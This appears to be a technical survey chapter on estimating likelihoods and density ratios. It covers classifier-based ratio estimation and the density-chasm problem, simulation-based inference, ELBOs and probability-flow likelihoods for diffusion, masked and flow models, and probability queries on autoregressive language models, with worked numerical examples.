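If the training set contains equal numbers of samples from p and q, and D(x) = 0.8, then x is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable under p as under q. If it contains n_p samples from p and n_q from q, the ratio is D(x)/(1 − D(x)) times n_q/n_p.

Minimizing the standard classifier loss gives this answer. At a given x, the expected loss is proportional to −p(x) log D − q(x) log(1 − D). Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives p(x)/D = q(x)/(1 − D), which rearranges to the formula above. A GAN's discriminator is a classifier of this kind.

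Trained classifiers are not ideal, but Brehmer and colleagues describe a correction that works as long as D rises whenever the true ratio does. We simulate equal numbers of new outcomes from both distributions, group them by the value of D, and count how many in each group came from each distribution. If 80% of the outcomes with D near 0.9 come from p, the ratio for that group is 80/20 = 4, not the 0.9/0.1 = 9 we would get from D directly.

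If q has a known density, as a Gaussian does, multiplying the estimated ratio by q(x) also gives an estimate of the score p(x). In principle this works for any sampler, but in practice images and Gaussian noise are so easy to tell apart that the classifier can separate them without learning the ratio.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They measure the distance between p and q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and find that classifiers typically become unreliable above about 20 nats. At a ratio of e²⁰, or about 485 million, the ideal D is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. A classifier that returns 0.999999 implies a ratio of only one million, 485 times too low, but its extra loss on that example is about one millionth, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. Samples from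 q that land where p is dense could correct it, but they are far too rare to appear in a normal training set.

More data helps very slowly. Rhodes and colleagues trained a classifier with one parameter to distinguish a Gaussian of width one millionth from one of width 1, using 10,000 samples. The best fit to the samples was far from the true ratio, and the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. The KL divergence in this example is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats is a rough guide at best.

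Their remedy is to split one easy classification problem into several harder ones. With intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between p and q, the ratio becomes a product:

p/q = (p/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_m/q).

Blending samples from p with samples from q in changing proportions gives samples from the intermediate distributions. A separate classifier estimates each factor. If ten factors share 20 nats equally, each ratio is about e², or 7.4, and the ideal D is 0.88, which a classifier can learn from a modest number of samples. *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) takes this to the limit of infinitely many steps and learns how fast the log-density changes along the path. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) notes that this removes the need to choose the number of steps.

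The weak point is that every classifier is applied to the same x, although most were trained on blends that look nothing like it. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments but wanted a deeper analysis. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* that intermediate steps make training easier without removing the difficulty at test time. They study the average of log(p/q) over data from a third distribution, which is what we need when neither hypothesis is exactly true. If the KL divergences from the data to the two hypotheses add up to 200 nats, this average must lie in a range 200 nats wide. They prove that, with high probability, a guaranteed confidence interval based on N data points can be at most 2 log N nats narrower than that range, which is 18 nats for 10,000 points. This holds even if p and q are known exactly.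 The limit applies to guarantees that must cover every possible data distribution, and estimates for well-behaved data can be much better.

A classifier can't estimate the density ratio p/q when that ratio doesn't exist. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) list two such cases in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*: p produces outcomes that q never does, or p and q lie on different thin surfaces. The second case usually applies when p and q are both GANs.

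### From matching simulations to neural networks

Scientists usually want to compare a range of parameter values θ, such as infection rates or particle masses. *Simulation-based inference* estimates the posterior p(θ | x) from runs of the simulator alone. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate this with a simulated ball throw. The parameter θ is the throwing angle, and the data x is the measured distance, which also depends on random tailwind and measurement error. If the ball lands at 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both reach that distance, while an intermediate one would go too far.

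The classical method, *approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC), is a relaxed form of rejection sampling. It draws an angle from the prior, simulates a throw, and keeps the angle if the simulated distance is within a tolerance ε of 13 metres. A small ε gives an accurate posterior but keeps few samples. This trade-off gets much worse with more measurements. With one distance, halving a small ε halves the number of angles kept, but with ten independent measurements it divides the number by about 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Users therefore compress the data into a few summary statistics, which may discard relevant information. *Likelihood-free inference by ratio estimation* (Thomas, Dutta and colleagues, 2016) describes an older alternative, synthetic likelihood, which runs the simulator many times at one θ and fits a Gaussian to the summary statistics. This gives a score for the observed data, but a poor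 one if the statistics are far from Gaussian.

Neural methods use every simulation instead of discarding most. They all begin by drawing many values of θ from the prior and simulating an x for each, but they differ in which distribution the network learns from these pairs.

*Neural posterior estimation* trains a network q(θ | x) that takes data and returns a distribution over parameters. The loss is the average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs, which is smallest when q equals the true posterior. Deistler and colleagues trained a normalizing flow this way on 1,000 simulated throws. For throws of 13, 15 or 16 metres, it returned a posterior in a single pass, with no further simulation. This is *amortised inference*, in which most of the computation happens once, during training, and analysing each later observation takes little computation. The trained network can sample parameters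 and score them, but it does not score the data.

*Neural likelihood estimation* trains a network q(x | θ) to imitate the simulator. If the network is a flow, it can score data, which the simulator cannot do. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) reports that physicists still prefer flows for estimating densities, even though diffusion and flow-matching models now produce the best samples. Multiplying q(x | θ) by the prior gives the posterior up to a constant, and MCMC can draw samples from it. However, the network has to model every detail of the data, including details that carry no information about θ.

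*Neural ratio estimation* applies the classifier trick to distinguish simulated pairs (θ, x) from the same pairs after shuffling, which matches each x with an unrelated θ. The resulting ratio is p(x | θ)/p(x), and multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior. Dividing the ratio for one parameter value by the ratio for another cancels p(x) and leaves the likelihood ratio between them. The density chasm is a problem here too, because the more informative the data are about the parameters, the easier it is to tell real pairs from shuffled ones and the harder it is to learn the ratio.

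| Method | What it can score afterwards | How it samples the posterior | If the prior changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Data, crudely, from the share of simulations kept at each θ | Keeps the matching parameters | Repeat or reweight |
| Posterior estimation | Parameters given data | One pass per sample | Usually retrain |
| Likelihood estimation | Data given parameters | MCMC | Substitute the new prior |
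| Ratio estimation | Data under one θ relative to another | MCMC | Substitute the new prior |

*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes the same trade-off between fast posterior estimation and the flexibility of the other two neural methods. It adds that all three have sequential versions, which concentrate new simulations on promising parameters. These versions need fewer simulations but are not fully amortised.

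Comparing two simulators requires the evidence p(x), the likelihood averaged over the prior. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, note that this integral is generally hard to compute. Someone with both a posterior network and a likelihood network can avoid the integral by rearranging Bayes' rule as p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x). The result should be the same for every θ, so if it varies, at least one of the networks is inaccurate.

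All of these methods use only the simulator's inputs and outputs. Brehmer and colleagues also record the hidden steps of each run. The probability of a complete history, hidden steps included, is usually easy to compute. Suppose two paths on a Galton board lead to the same bin. Under θ₀ they have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and under θ₁ both have probability 0.1. The likelihood ratios for the individual paths are then 3 and 1. Among balls dropped under θ₁ that reach this bin, the two paths are equally common, so the average ratio is 2. This is also the true likelihood ratio for the bin, 0.4/0.2. A network trained with squared error to predict the path ratio from the bin alone learns this average. It therefore learns the intractable ratio from tractable ones, and it needs fewer simulations than a classifier trained only on outcomes and the θ that produced each one.

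### Testing whether the posterior is right

A trained network always returns a posterior, even a bad one. *Simulation-based calibration* tests the network on cases with a known answer. The tester draws a true θ from the prior, simulates data, and checks whether the network's 90% interval contains the true value. Over many repetitions, 90% of these intervals should contain it, and the same should hold at every other level. If fewer do, the posterior is overconfident, meaning too narrow. Another version ranks the true value among samples from the posterior. As *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) explains, an overconfident posterior gives a U-shaped histogram of ranks, because the true value lands too often at the extremes.

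Overconfidence is the more dangerous error in science because it can rule out correct parameter values, while an overly wide posterior only wastes information. Overconfidence is common enough that *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis on the problem, asks whether the field is in crisis. The thesis summarises each method's coverage in one number, zero for a calibrated posterior and negative for an overconfident one. It also proposes "balanced" estimators, which favour wider posteriors.

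Recent results are better but uneven. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) trains one model to sample both posteriors and likelihoods. With 30,000 simulations per task and 1,000 test cases, its posteriors had close to the right coverage on most benchmark tasks. They were slightly overconfident on one task and clearly so on another, where the data included 92 irrelevant noise measurements that the model also had to learn to generate. Its likelihoods were too wide for a standard predator-prey model and a standard epidemic model. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* reports mild overconfidence for a damped oscillator after training on 5,000 simulations. That test used 200 cases, so the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and a small shortfall could be partly chance.

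Good coverage does not show that a posterior is useful, because a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would have perfect coverage. Coverage is also an average over the prior, so intervals that are too narrow for some observations can cancel out intervals that are too wide for others. Where a slower method has already produced a trusted posterior, a stricter test is to train a classifier to tell the network's samples from the trusted ones. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier can hardly distinguish the two. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses this test on a standard set of benchmark simulators.

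Neither test can detect that a simulator misrepresents the world, because both use data from the simulator. Deistler and colleagues call a simulator *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters produces data like the real observations, and warn that this can severely distort the results. Suppose the ball simulator includes only tailwinds, but the real throw was into a strong headwind. The simulator may almost never produce the measured distance. Training would then barely constrain the network's output for that distance, and the network may return a narrow posterior around a wrong angle even after passing every coverage test. Simulating new throws from the inferred angles and comparing them with the measured distance can expose the mismatch.

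One way to reduce misspecification is to add *nuisance parameters*, which describe things that affect the data but that nobody wants to measure, such as wind direction. Dax and colleagues point out that this is easy in simulation-based inference. The simulator draws the nuisance parameters at random along with θ, but the network is trained only on θ and the simulated data, so the posterior it learns averages over the nuisance parameters. This covers only the errors that someone thought to include, and adding many nuisance parameters can require far more simulations.

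## How diffusion and flow models compute a likelihood

Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model gives every possible outcome a density, which we can compute or at least bound. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes several equivalent ways to understand these models, two of which lead to a likelihood. If we treat the noisy stages between data and pure noise as hidden variables, as in a VAE, we get a lower bound on the likelihood. If we treat generation as a smooth flow, we get the likelihood itself as an integral, which usually takes hundreds of network evaluations to compute.

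### The evidence lower bound

Suppose a model draws a hidden variable z and then an outcome x, so that p(x) = ∫ p(x, z) dz. Choose any distribution q(z | x) that is easy to sample and score and that covers every z that could have produced x. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average over samples from q:

p(x) = E_q[ p(x, z) / q(z | x) ].

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

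log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x, z) − log q(z | x) ].

The right-hand side is the ELBO. It is lower than the log-likelihood by the KL divergence between q(z | x) and the true posterior p(z | x), so the bound is tight when q approximates the posterior well.

For example, suppose only two hidden values, A and B, could have produced x, with p(x, A) = 0.03 and p(x, B) = 0.01. The likelihood is 0.04. If q gives each value probability 1/2, the ratios inside the average are 0.06 and 0.02, and averaging their logarithms gives log 0.035. If q gives A its posterior probability of 3/4, both ratios are 0.04 and the bound is exact.

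Bayes' rule compares likelihoods, and two lower bounds can't show which likelihood is higher. If two hypotheses have ELBOs of −100 and −105, either could have the higher likelihood. An upper bound would help, and *SPG* (2025) derives one for text diffusion models from a general inequality. To compute it, we raise the ratios to a power β of at least 1, average them, take the logarithm and divide by β. In the example with equal weights, β = 2 gives log 0.045, so the likelihood must lie between 0.035 and 0.045. In practice we have to estimate the upper bound from samples, and the estimate may fall below the true likelihood because a small batch can miss the largest ratios, which affect the bound most.

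In a diffusion model, z is the whole sequence of noisy versions of x, and q is the noising process, which needs no training. The ELBO splits into three parts. The first measures how far the fully noised data is from the pure noise that generation starts from, and is close to zero if the process adds enough noise. The second measures how well the last denoising step recovers x. The third adds up, over the steps in between, how far the model's denoising is from the ideal denoising given x. With Gaussian noise, this third part is a weighted squared error in predicting the clean data. The ELBO is high if the model can restore x from every level of noise.

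Each noise level needs its own run of the network. In *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-Based Models*, Ai, He and colleagues (2025) put the total at hundreds to thousands of evaluations per outcome. Evaluating a random selection of noise levels takes less computation but adds sampling error to a number that is already only a bound.

### Text models that fill in masks

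Masked diffusion language models hide tokens (words or pieces of words) behind a mask symbol instead of adding Gaussian noise, which makes little sense for words, and a network learns to fill them in. To generate text, the model starts with every token masked and reveals a few at a time. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple ELBO for these models. We draw a masking rate t uniformly between 0 and 1, mask each token with probability t, add up the log-probabilities that the network gives to the true tokens behind the masks, and divide the sum by t. The bound is the average of this quantity over many draws.

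This ELBO is also the text's log probability averaged over the orders in which the model could have revealed the tokens. For example, in a two-token text, suppose the network gives the first token probability 0.5 and then the second 0.4, for a product of 0.2. In the opposite order, it gives the second token 0.25 and then the first 0.2, for a product of 0.05. A consistent joint distribution would give the same product in both orders, but a network's separate predictions don't have to be consistent. A model that picks the order at random produces this text with probability (0.2 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125. The ELBO averages the logarithms instead, which gives log 0.1.

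A text of L tokens can be revealed in at least L! orders, so computing the true average is infeasible. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out a second problem in *DUEL*: the leading open models choose the order by a fixed rule, such as revealing the token the network is most confident about, rather than at random. In the example, always going from left to right produces the text with probability 0.2, and always going from right to left produces it with probability 0.05. The second value is below the lower bound of 0.1 because that bound applies only to random order. The same trained network therefore defines a different distribution for each way of choosing positions.

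A fixed rule also makes the exact likelihood easy to compute. Only one order could have led to a given text, and we can find it by replaying generation. At each step, we use the rule to pick the positions, reveal the true tokens there instead of sampling new ones, and add their log-probabilities to a running total. This takes as many network evaluations as generating the text.

Turok and colleagues compared the two calculations using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

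| Test text | Masked model, ELBO | Masked model, exact | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (small models) | at most 22.98 | 21.86 | 17.54 |
| Wikipedia (8 billion parameters) | at most 15.29 | 14.50 | 7.94 |
| News (8 billion parameters) | at most 85.17 | 78.91 | 41.29 |

The exact values narrow the gap to autoregressive models, but most of it remains. They also lower the estimate of how much more computation masked models need to match autoregressive ones, from 16 times as much to about 9 times. When Turok and colleagues used likelihoods to choose among multiple-choice answers, the exact values raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on all six tasks, by up to 9.7 percentage points. These gains come both from removing the looseness of the bound and from evaluating a different, better sampler.

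The method doesn't work for samplers that change tokens they have already revealed, because many sequences of steps can then lead to the same text. Kuleshov and colleagues report that such revision is common in recent models. One alternative to masking starts from random tokens and can change any of them at any step.

### The probability-flow ODE

Adding noise to data spreads its distribution out, and a deterministic motion can spread it in the same way. Let p_t be the distribution of the data after adding Gaussian noise of variance t. If every point moves with velocity

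dx/dt = −½ ∇ log p_t(x),

the moving points have distribution p_t at every time t. The score function points towards higher density, so the minus sign moves points away from crowded regions. This is the probability-flow ODE. Ranganath and Singhal (2026), in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, stress that it matches the noising process only in its distribution at each time. The individual paths are different, and unlike the random ones they can be retraced.

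Solving the equation backwards from noise generates a sample. Solving it forwards from a given outcome x₀ leads to a point x_T in the noise, where we know the density. We then only need to know how much space has stretched along the way, because density falls as points spread apart. The relative growth rate of a small volume around a moving point is the *divergence* of the velocity v, which is the sum of ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ over all D dimensions. Therefore

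log p₀(x₀) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ div v(x_t, t) dt.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) uses this formula to compute likelihoods for diffusion models, with a trained network in place of the true score function.

We can check the formula on data with a standard normal distribution in one dimension. After adding noise of variance t, the data has variance 1 + t and score function −x/(1 + t). The velocity is x/(2(1 + t)), so a point that starts at x₀ ends at x₀√(1 + T). The divergence is 1/(2(1 + t)), which integrates to ½ log(1 + T). The density at the end point is that of a Gaussian with variance 1 + T:

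log p_T(x_T) = −½ log(2π) − ½ log(1 + T) − x₀²/2.

Adding the integral cancels the middle term and leaves −½ log(2π) − x₀²/2, the standard normal log-density. With T = 3 and x₀ = 1, the point moves to 2, where the density is 0.121. Space has stretched by a factor of 2, so the original density is twice that, or 0.242.

A trained network has no such closed form, so a numerical solver has to approximate the path in small steps. In the example, a solver that goes to T = 3 in a single step keeps the velocity and the divergence at their starting values, which are both 0.5. It moves the point to 2.5 and gives an integral of 1.5, although the true integral is 0.69. The estimated density is then 0.41, which is higher than the peak of the standard normal density. The log-density is too high by about 0.5 nats, and an error of that size in each of the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image would add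 up to about 1,600 nats. Ai and colleagues say an accurate likelihood typically takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations.

*Flow-matching models* learn a velocity directly instead of deriving it from a score function. The same integral gives their likelihood, up to the sign convention for time.

### Hutchinson's trace estimator

Computing the divergence exactly takes about D backward passes through the network at every solver step, or 3,072 for the small colour image. The usual shortcut is *Hutchinson's trace estimator*. The divergence is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives ∂vᵢ/∂xⱼ. If we draw a random vector ε whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of εᵀJε equals the trace, because the off-diagonal terms average to zero. We can compute εᵀJε in about one pass, without writing out J.

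The matrix J with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3) has trace 4. If each entry of ε is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then εᵀJε is 8 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. The average equals the trace, but each draw is off by 4.

Sources disagree on how much this noise matters. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) presents the log-likelihood estimate as unbiased, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the noise negligible in practice. But *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (OuYang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says that the variance can become prohibitively large, and that the computation needed to keep the precision constant may grow with the square of the dimension.

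Both views can be right, because they suit different uses. Researchers who compare models usually report bits per dimension, averaged over a whole test set. For one image with 3,072 dimensions, an error of 10 nats changes this figure by only 0.005 bits, and averaging over thousands of images shrinks the error further. But in Bayes' rule, the same error changes the likelihood of a single piece of evidence by a factor of 22,000. Exponentiating an unbiased estimate of the log-likelihood also gives a biased estimate of the likelihood. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the estimated likelihood is on average e², or 7.4, times too high. Averaging over more random vectors reduces both problems but takes proportionally more computation.

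### From the score function to a density

Computing the value of the density requires the score functions at all noise levels, because the score function at a single level leaves the density's scale unknown. At the highest noise level the distribution is a known Gaussian, which fixes the scale.

Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning*, make this precise with an identity that needs neither an ODE nor a divergence. It uses a noising process that shrinks the data towards zero as it adds noise, so that the distribution converges to a standard Gaussian. Let s_t be the score function of the noised data at time t, and let r_t be the score function of noised copies of the single point x₀, which is known in closed form. Then, for a long enough process,

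−log p(x₀) ≈ ∫ ( E[ ‖s_t‖² − 2 s_t · r_t ] + D ) dt + (D/2) log(2πe),

where the average is over noised copies of x₀. Up to constants, the expression inside the integral is the loss that diffusion models minimise in training. The negative log-density at a point is therefore the training loss at that point, summed over noise levels, plus a known constant. For standard normal data in one dimension, the integral converges to (x₀² − 1)/2, and adding ½ log(2πe) gives x₀²/2 + ½ log(2π), which is correct. Chewi and colleagues do not claim the identity as new, and note that a similar formula had already served as a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

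Their main result allows for errors in the learned score functions. If the data has bounded variance and a score function that doesn't change too abruptly, a polynomial-time algorithm can turn accurate score functions into a density estimate whose log-density is off by at most about ε on average. The number of queries to the score functions grows roughly as D²/ε², where D is the dimension of the data. The score functions must also be more accurate in higher dimensions, with an error of roughly ε/√D or less.

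So the OR-gate circuits, which are easy to sample but hard to score, have no close counterpart among diffusion models that meet these conditions. Anyone with sufficiently accurate score functions can sample from the distribution and approximate its density at most points. Chewi and colleagues used the result to turn an existing sampler for a broad class of Gaussian mixtures into a density estimator, which the sampler's designers had left as an open problem.

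The guarantee covers all but a small fraction of samples from the data distribution. If the average error is 0.01 nats, at most 1% of samples can have an error above 1 nat, and at most 0.1% an error above 10 nats. Nothing limits the error at a point that the distribution almost never produces, and evidence is often such a point under a wrong hypothesis. The estimated density also may not integrate to 1, and Chewi and colleagues know of no general way to correct this.

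If accurate score functions lead efficiently to densities, then score functions are hard to learn wherever densities are. Chewi and colleagues apply this to mixtures of Gaussians in which the number of components grows as some power of the dimension. Learning their densities efficiently, even at only most points, would solve *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations. Cryptographers widely believe that this problem is intractable and build encryption on it. If they are right, no polynomial-time method can learn accurate score functions for all such mixtures. It is an open question whether learning to sample from these mixtures is also hard, because a good sampler might not use score functions.

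### Generators that take only a few steps

Sampling from diffusion models once took a thousand steps or more. Newer models learn a *flow map*, which jumps from one time to a much later one, and can generate an image in one to eight steps. But a jump gives only the end point, not the divergence along the way. We could treat the jump as a single change of variables, but the network may not be invertible. Even if it is, OuYang and colleagues note that computing the volume change takes time proportional to D³.

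In December 2025, Ai and colleagues made the likelihood computable again with a method called F2D2. They add a second output to the network that predicts the average divergence over the whole jump. In one version, they train the network so that each long jump matches two half-length jumps in both its endpoint and its total divergence. For very short jumps, the divergence comes from an ordinary flow-matching model or Hutchinson's estimator.

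The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension. The slow teacher model gets 3.12 with 1,024 steps, so the best result is the one closest to 3.12, not the lowest.

| Model | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, run with few steps | −9.93 | −24.01 | −52.85 | −111.19 |
| MeanFlow, a few-step model | −9.00 | −21.26 | −46.63 | −97.59 |
| MeanFlow with F2D2 | 2.38 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 3.51 |
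| Distilled teacher with F2D2 | 3.12 | 2.87 | 2.38 | 1.62 |

No image can take a negative number of bits to encode, so the values in the first two rows are meaningless. They are wrong in the same direction as the single large step in the one-dimensional example. F2D2 brings the values into a plausible range with little loss of image quality, but the distilled model's four-step value is still 0.25 bits per dimension too low, or 768 bits for a whole image. MeanFlow's one-step value is closer to the teacher's than its four-step value is, which suggests that the agreement is partly luck.

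In *A Long-Short Flow-Map Perspective for Drifting Models*, Li and Zhu (2026) also propose training a model to learn how the density changes, for a family of single-step generators.

OuYang and colleagues improved on F2D2 in June 2026 with SCALLOP, a method that avoids Hutchinson's estimator in training. The change in log-density along a path comes partly from the point's movement and partly from the change in the distribution itself. Both parts are known in closed form for noised copies of a single training example, so SCALLOP trains a network on these simple targets, and the network learns the right average. In molecular simulation, which uses the likelihoods to reweight samples, SCALLOP was up to ten times faster than the fastest existing alternative.

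They also measured the error for each image separately, which matters much more for Bayesian inference than the average over a test set. On 64 × 64-pixel photographs of faces, both methods matched the teacher's average of 1.75 bits per dimension at four steps. But for a typical image, F2D2 was off by 0.24 bits per dimension and SCALLOP by 0.12. With 12,288 dimensions, even the smaller error is almost 1,500 bits. Some of this may be noise in the teacher's own values, and errors shared by two hypotheses would cancel in a ratio. Still, errors this large could easily exceed the difference in log-likelihood between two similar models. The theoretical guarantees of OuYang and colleagues don't cover the errors from taking only a few steps.

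Even the slow calculation was infeasible for one large text model. In *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps*, Davis, Filippova and colleagues (2026) trained a flow model with 1.7 billion parameters that can generate text in as few as four steps. It represents each token as a vector with about 100,000 entries, one for each token in its vocabulary, so a text of 2,048 tokens has about 200 million dimensions. Hutchinson's estimator would need many random vectors, each requiring a computationally heavy pass through the network. The model also converts its continuous output into text by picking the largest entry for each token. The probability of a text is therefore the integral of the density over every output that produces the same tokens, which requires further computation.

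Davis and colleagues used an ELBO instead, but don't know how tight it is. When they used it to pick answers on six multiple-choice benchmarks, the model got 47% on elementary science questions, where chance is 25% and a comparable autoregressive model got 73%. On two of the other benchmarks it did worse than chance. We can't tell from these results whether the model learned little or the bound is too loose to measure what it learned.

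### Which model the number describes

The same network can define several distributions, so a computed likelihood is useful only if it belongs to the one in question. The probability-flow ODE gives the likelihood of a deterministic sampler. Many diffusion models instead add fresh noise at each generation step, and the ELBO bounds the likelihood of that random sampler. The two samplers would have the same distribution if the score functions were perfect, but with learned ones they generally don't. Many image generators run diffusion on a compressed code and then decode it into an image. The integral then gives the density of the code, while the images lie on a thin surface, as they do for a GAN.

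*Guidance* changes the distribution deliberately. To make images match a prompt y more closely, a common method combines the predictions of a model that sees the prompt with those of one that doesn't. As Kuleshov and colleagues describe it, the aim is to sample from

p_γ(x | y) ∝ p(x | y)^γ p(x)^(1−γ),

where γ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose there are only two possible images. The first has probability 0.6 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, and the second has 0.4 and 0.7. With γ = 2, their weights are 0.6²/0.3 = 1.2 and 0.4²/0.7 = 0.23, so the guided model should produce the first image 84% of the time. Someone who scores that image with the prompted model alone gets 60%. With realistic images, normalising the weights would require a sum over every possible image.

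Even the formula is only approximate for a real sampler, which applies the guidance separately at each noise level, because guiding a distribution and then adding noise generally gives a different result from adding noise and then guiding. For a deterministic sampler, integrating the divergence of the guided velocity is an exact alternative, but it requires running both models at every step.

Distillation creates a similar mismatch. With a few-step generator, scoring an outcome and counting how often it appears in samples can give different answers, even with unlimited samples. The generator has its own distribution, but F2D2 trains its divergence output to match the teacher flow, and Ai and colleagues judge the result by how close it is to the teacher's likelihood. Most of their models also learned only forward jumps, from noise to data. Scoring an image requires backward jumps, which Ai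 and colleagues approximate by reversing the sign of forward ones. The bound that Davis and colleagues use depends only on the network's predictions for infinitely short jumps, so it does not test the long jumps that produce text in four steps.

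## What language model probabilities do and do not measure

An autoregressive language model can score any text exactly in a single pass, because the whole text is already known and the network can process every position at once. Generating the same text takes one pass per token, because each prediction depends on the previous tokens. Language models therefore score faster than they sample, while the reverse is true of diffusion models.

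This score belongs to one sequence of tokens, and even simple questions usually involve more than one. The probability that an answer begins with "Paris" includes every longer answer that starts that way, so it is larger than the probability that "Paris" is the whole answer, which has a further factor for the end-of-text marker. The vocabulary may also allow "Paris" to be written as one token or as two, "Par" and "is", and the probability of the letters is the sum over both. Training data normally contains only one of these splits, so the other usually adds little.

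### Many wordings, one meaning

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. Three wordings of the answer Paris have probabilities 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15, and one wording of the answer Lyon has 0.30. The Lyon wording is the most probable string, but Paris is the most probable meaning, with a total of 0.53.

Scoring the three wordings we thought of gives only a lower bound on the probability of the meaning, since there may be other wordings. Sampling doesn't require listing them. In 100 sampled answers, about 53 will mean Paris, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Someone or something still has to judge which answers mean the same thing, which is also a problem for measures of uncertainty such as semantic entropy.

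A common shortcut is to score each of a fixed set of options, but the scores depend on the options' lengths. A two-token option with probability 0.4 per token has a total probability of 0.16, while a ten-token option with probability 0.8 per token has only 0.11. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the ranking. Neither score is the probability of the option's meaning. Asking for a single letter, A or B, removes the difference in length, but the letter's probability can differ from how often the model would give that answer to an open question.

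Wording can also distort the result of Bayes' rule. Suppose a doctor compares two diagnoses by using a language model to score the sentence "She has a high temperature" after two prompts. One prompt mentions influenza and is written like clinical notes, and the other mentions a cold and is written in everyday English. Suppose also that the model gives fever a probability of 0.9 with influenza and 0.1 with a cold, so the fever favours influenza by 9 to 1. Clinical notes would usually say "febrile" or give the temperature in degrees, so only 1% of their reports of fever use the doctor's sentence, compared with 20% in everyday English. The sentence therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 after the influenza prompt and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 after the cold prompt, which favours a cold by more than 2 to 1 even though both scores are exact. Writing the two prompts in the same style would cancel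 most of the effect of wording.

### Events somewhere in the continuation

Many questions about a continuation concern whether or when something happens in it, rather than its exact text. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) treats these questions systematically. Its examples include which event will occur K steps from now, when event a will next occur, whether a will occur before b, and how many times a will occur in the next K steps. Each answer is the total probability of a set of possible futures.

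The number of possible futures grows exponentially with their length. One of Boyd and colleagues' datasets records which of 88 phone apps people open. To find the exact probability that a given app is the tenth one opened from now, we have to add up the probabilities of 88⁹ futures, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, if the model is a neural network whose predictions depend on the entire history. Boyd and colleagues note that such queries are NP-hard in general. A Markov chain needs only about 77,000 operations, because its next event depends only on the current one, so all paths that reach the same app can share the rest of the calculation.

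Their main method steers the samples towards the event. It works as follows when the question is whether a sentence will end at exactly the third token:

1. At each of the first two steps, remove the tokens that would end the sentence, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and sample from them.
2. At the third step, allow only tokens that end the sentence.
3. Multiply together the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at each step. This product is the sample's importance weight.
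4. Repeat and average the weights.

If the allowed tokens have total probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 along one sampled path, the path's weight is their product, 0.072. Another path might have a weight of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.017. The average of many weights converges to the true probability. Ordinary sampling records a 1 or a 0 for each path. The weights have the same average but lie between 0 and 1, so their variance can't be larger.

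How much this helps depends on why the event is rare. If the event has probability one in a million at the last step on every path, every weight is 10⁻⁶ and a single sample gives the right answer. If the event is instead certain on one path in a million and impossible on all others, the total probability is the same, but the method takes about a million samples to find the right path, as ordinary sampling would, because it chooses the earlier tokens without regard to the event.

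Boyd and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial sequences at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the sequences it finds gives a lower bound. A hybrid method adds up these probabilities exactly and estimates the rest by weighted sampling. Boyd and colleagues compared the three methods with equal numbers of network calls on product reviews, app use, online courses and Shakespeare's text, letter by letter, for events 3 to 11 steps ahead. The hybrid had the lowest median error throughout. On three of the four datasets, beam search's error rose steeply with the number of steps. App use was the exception because it is more predictable, so a few sequences hold most of the probability. When the researchers made the app-use model's predictions more random, beam search's error approached 100%.

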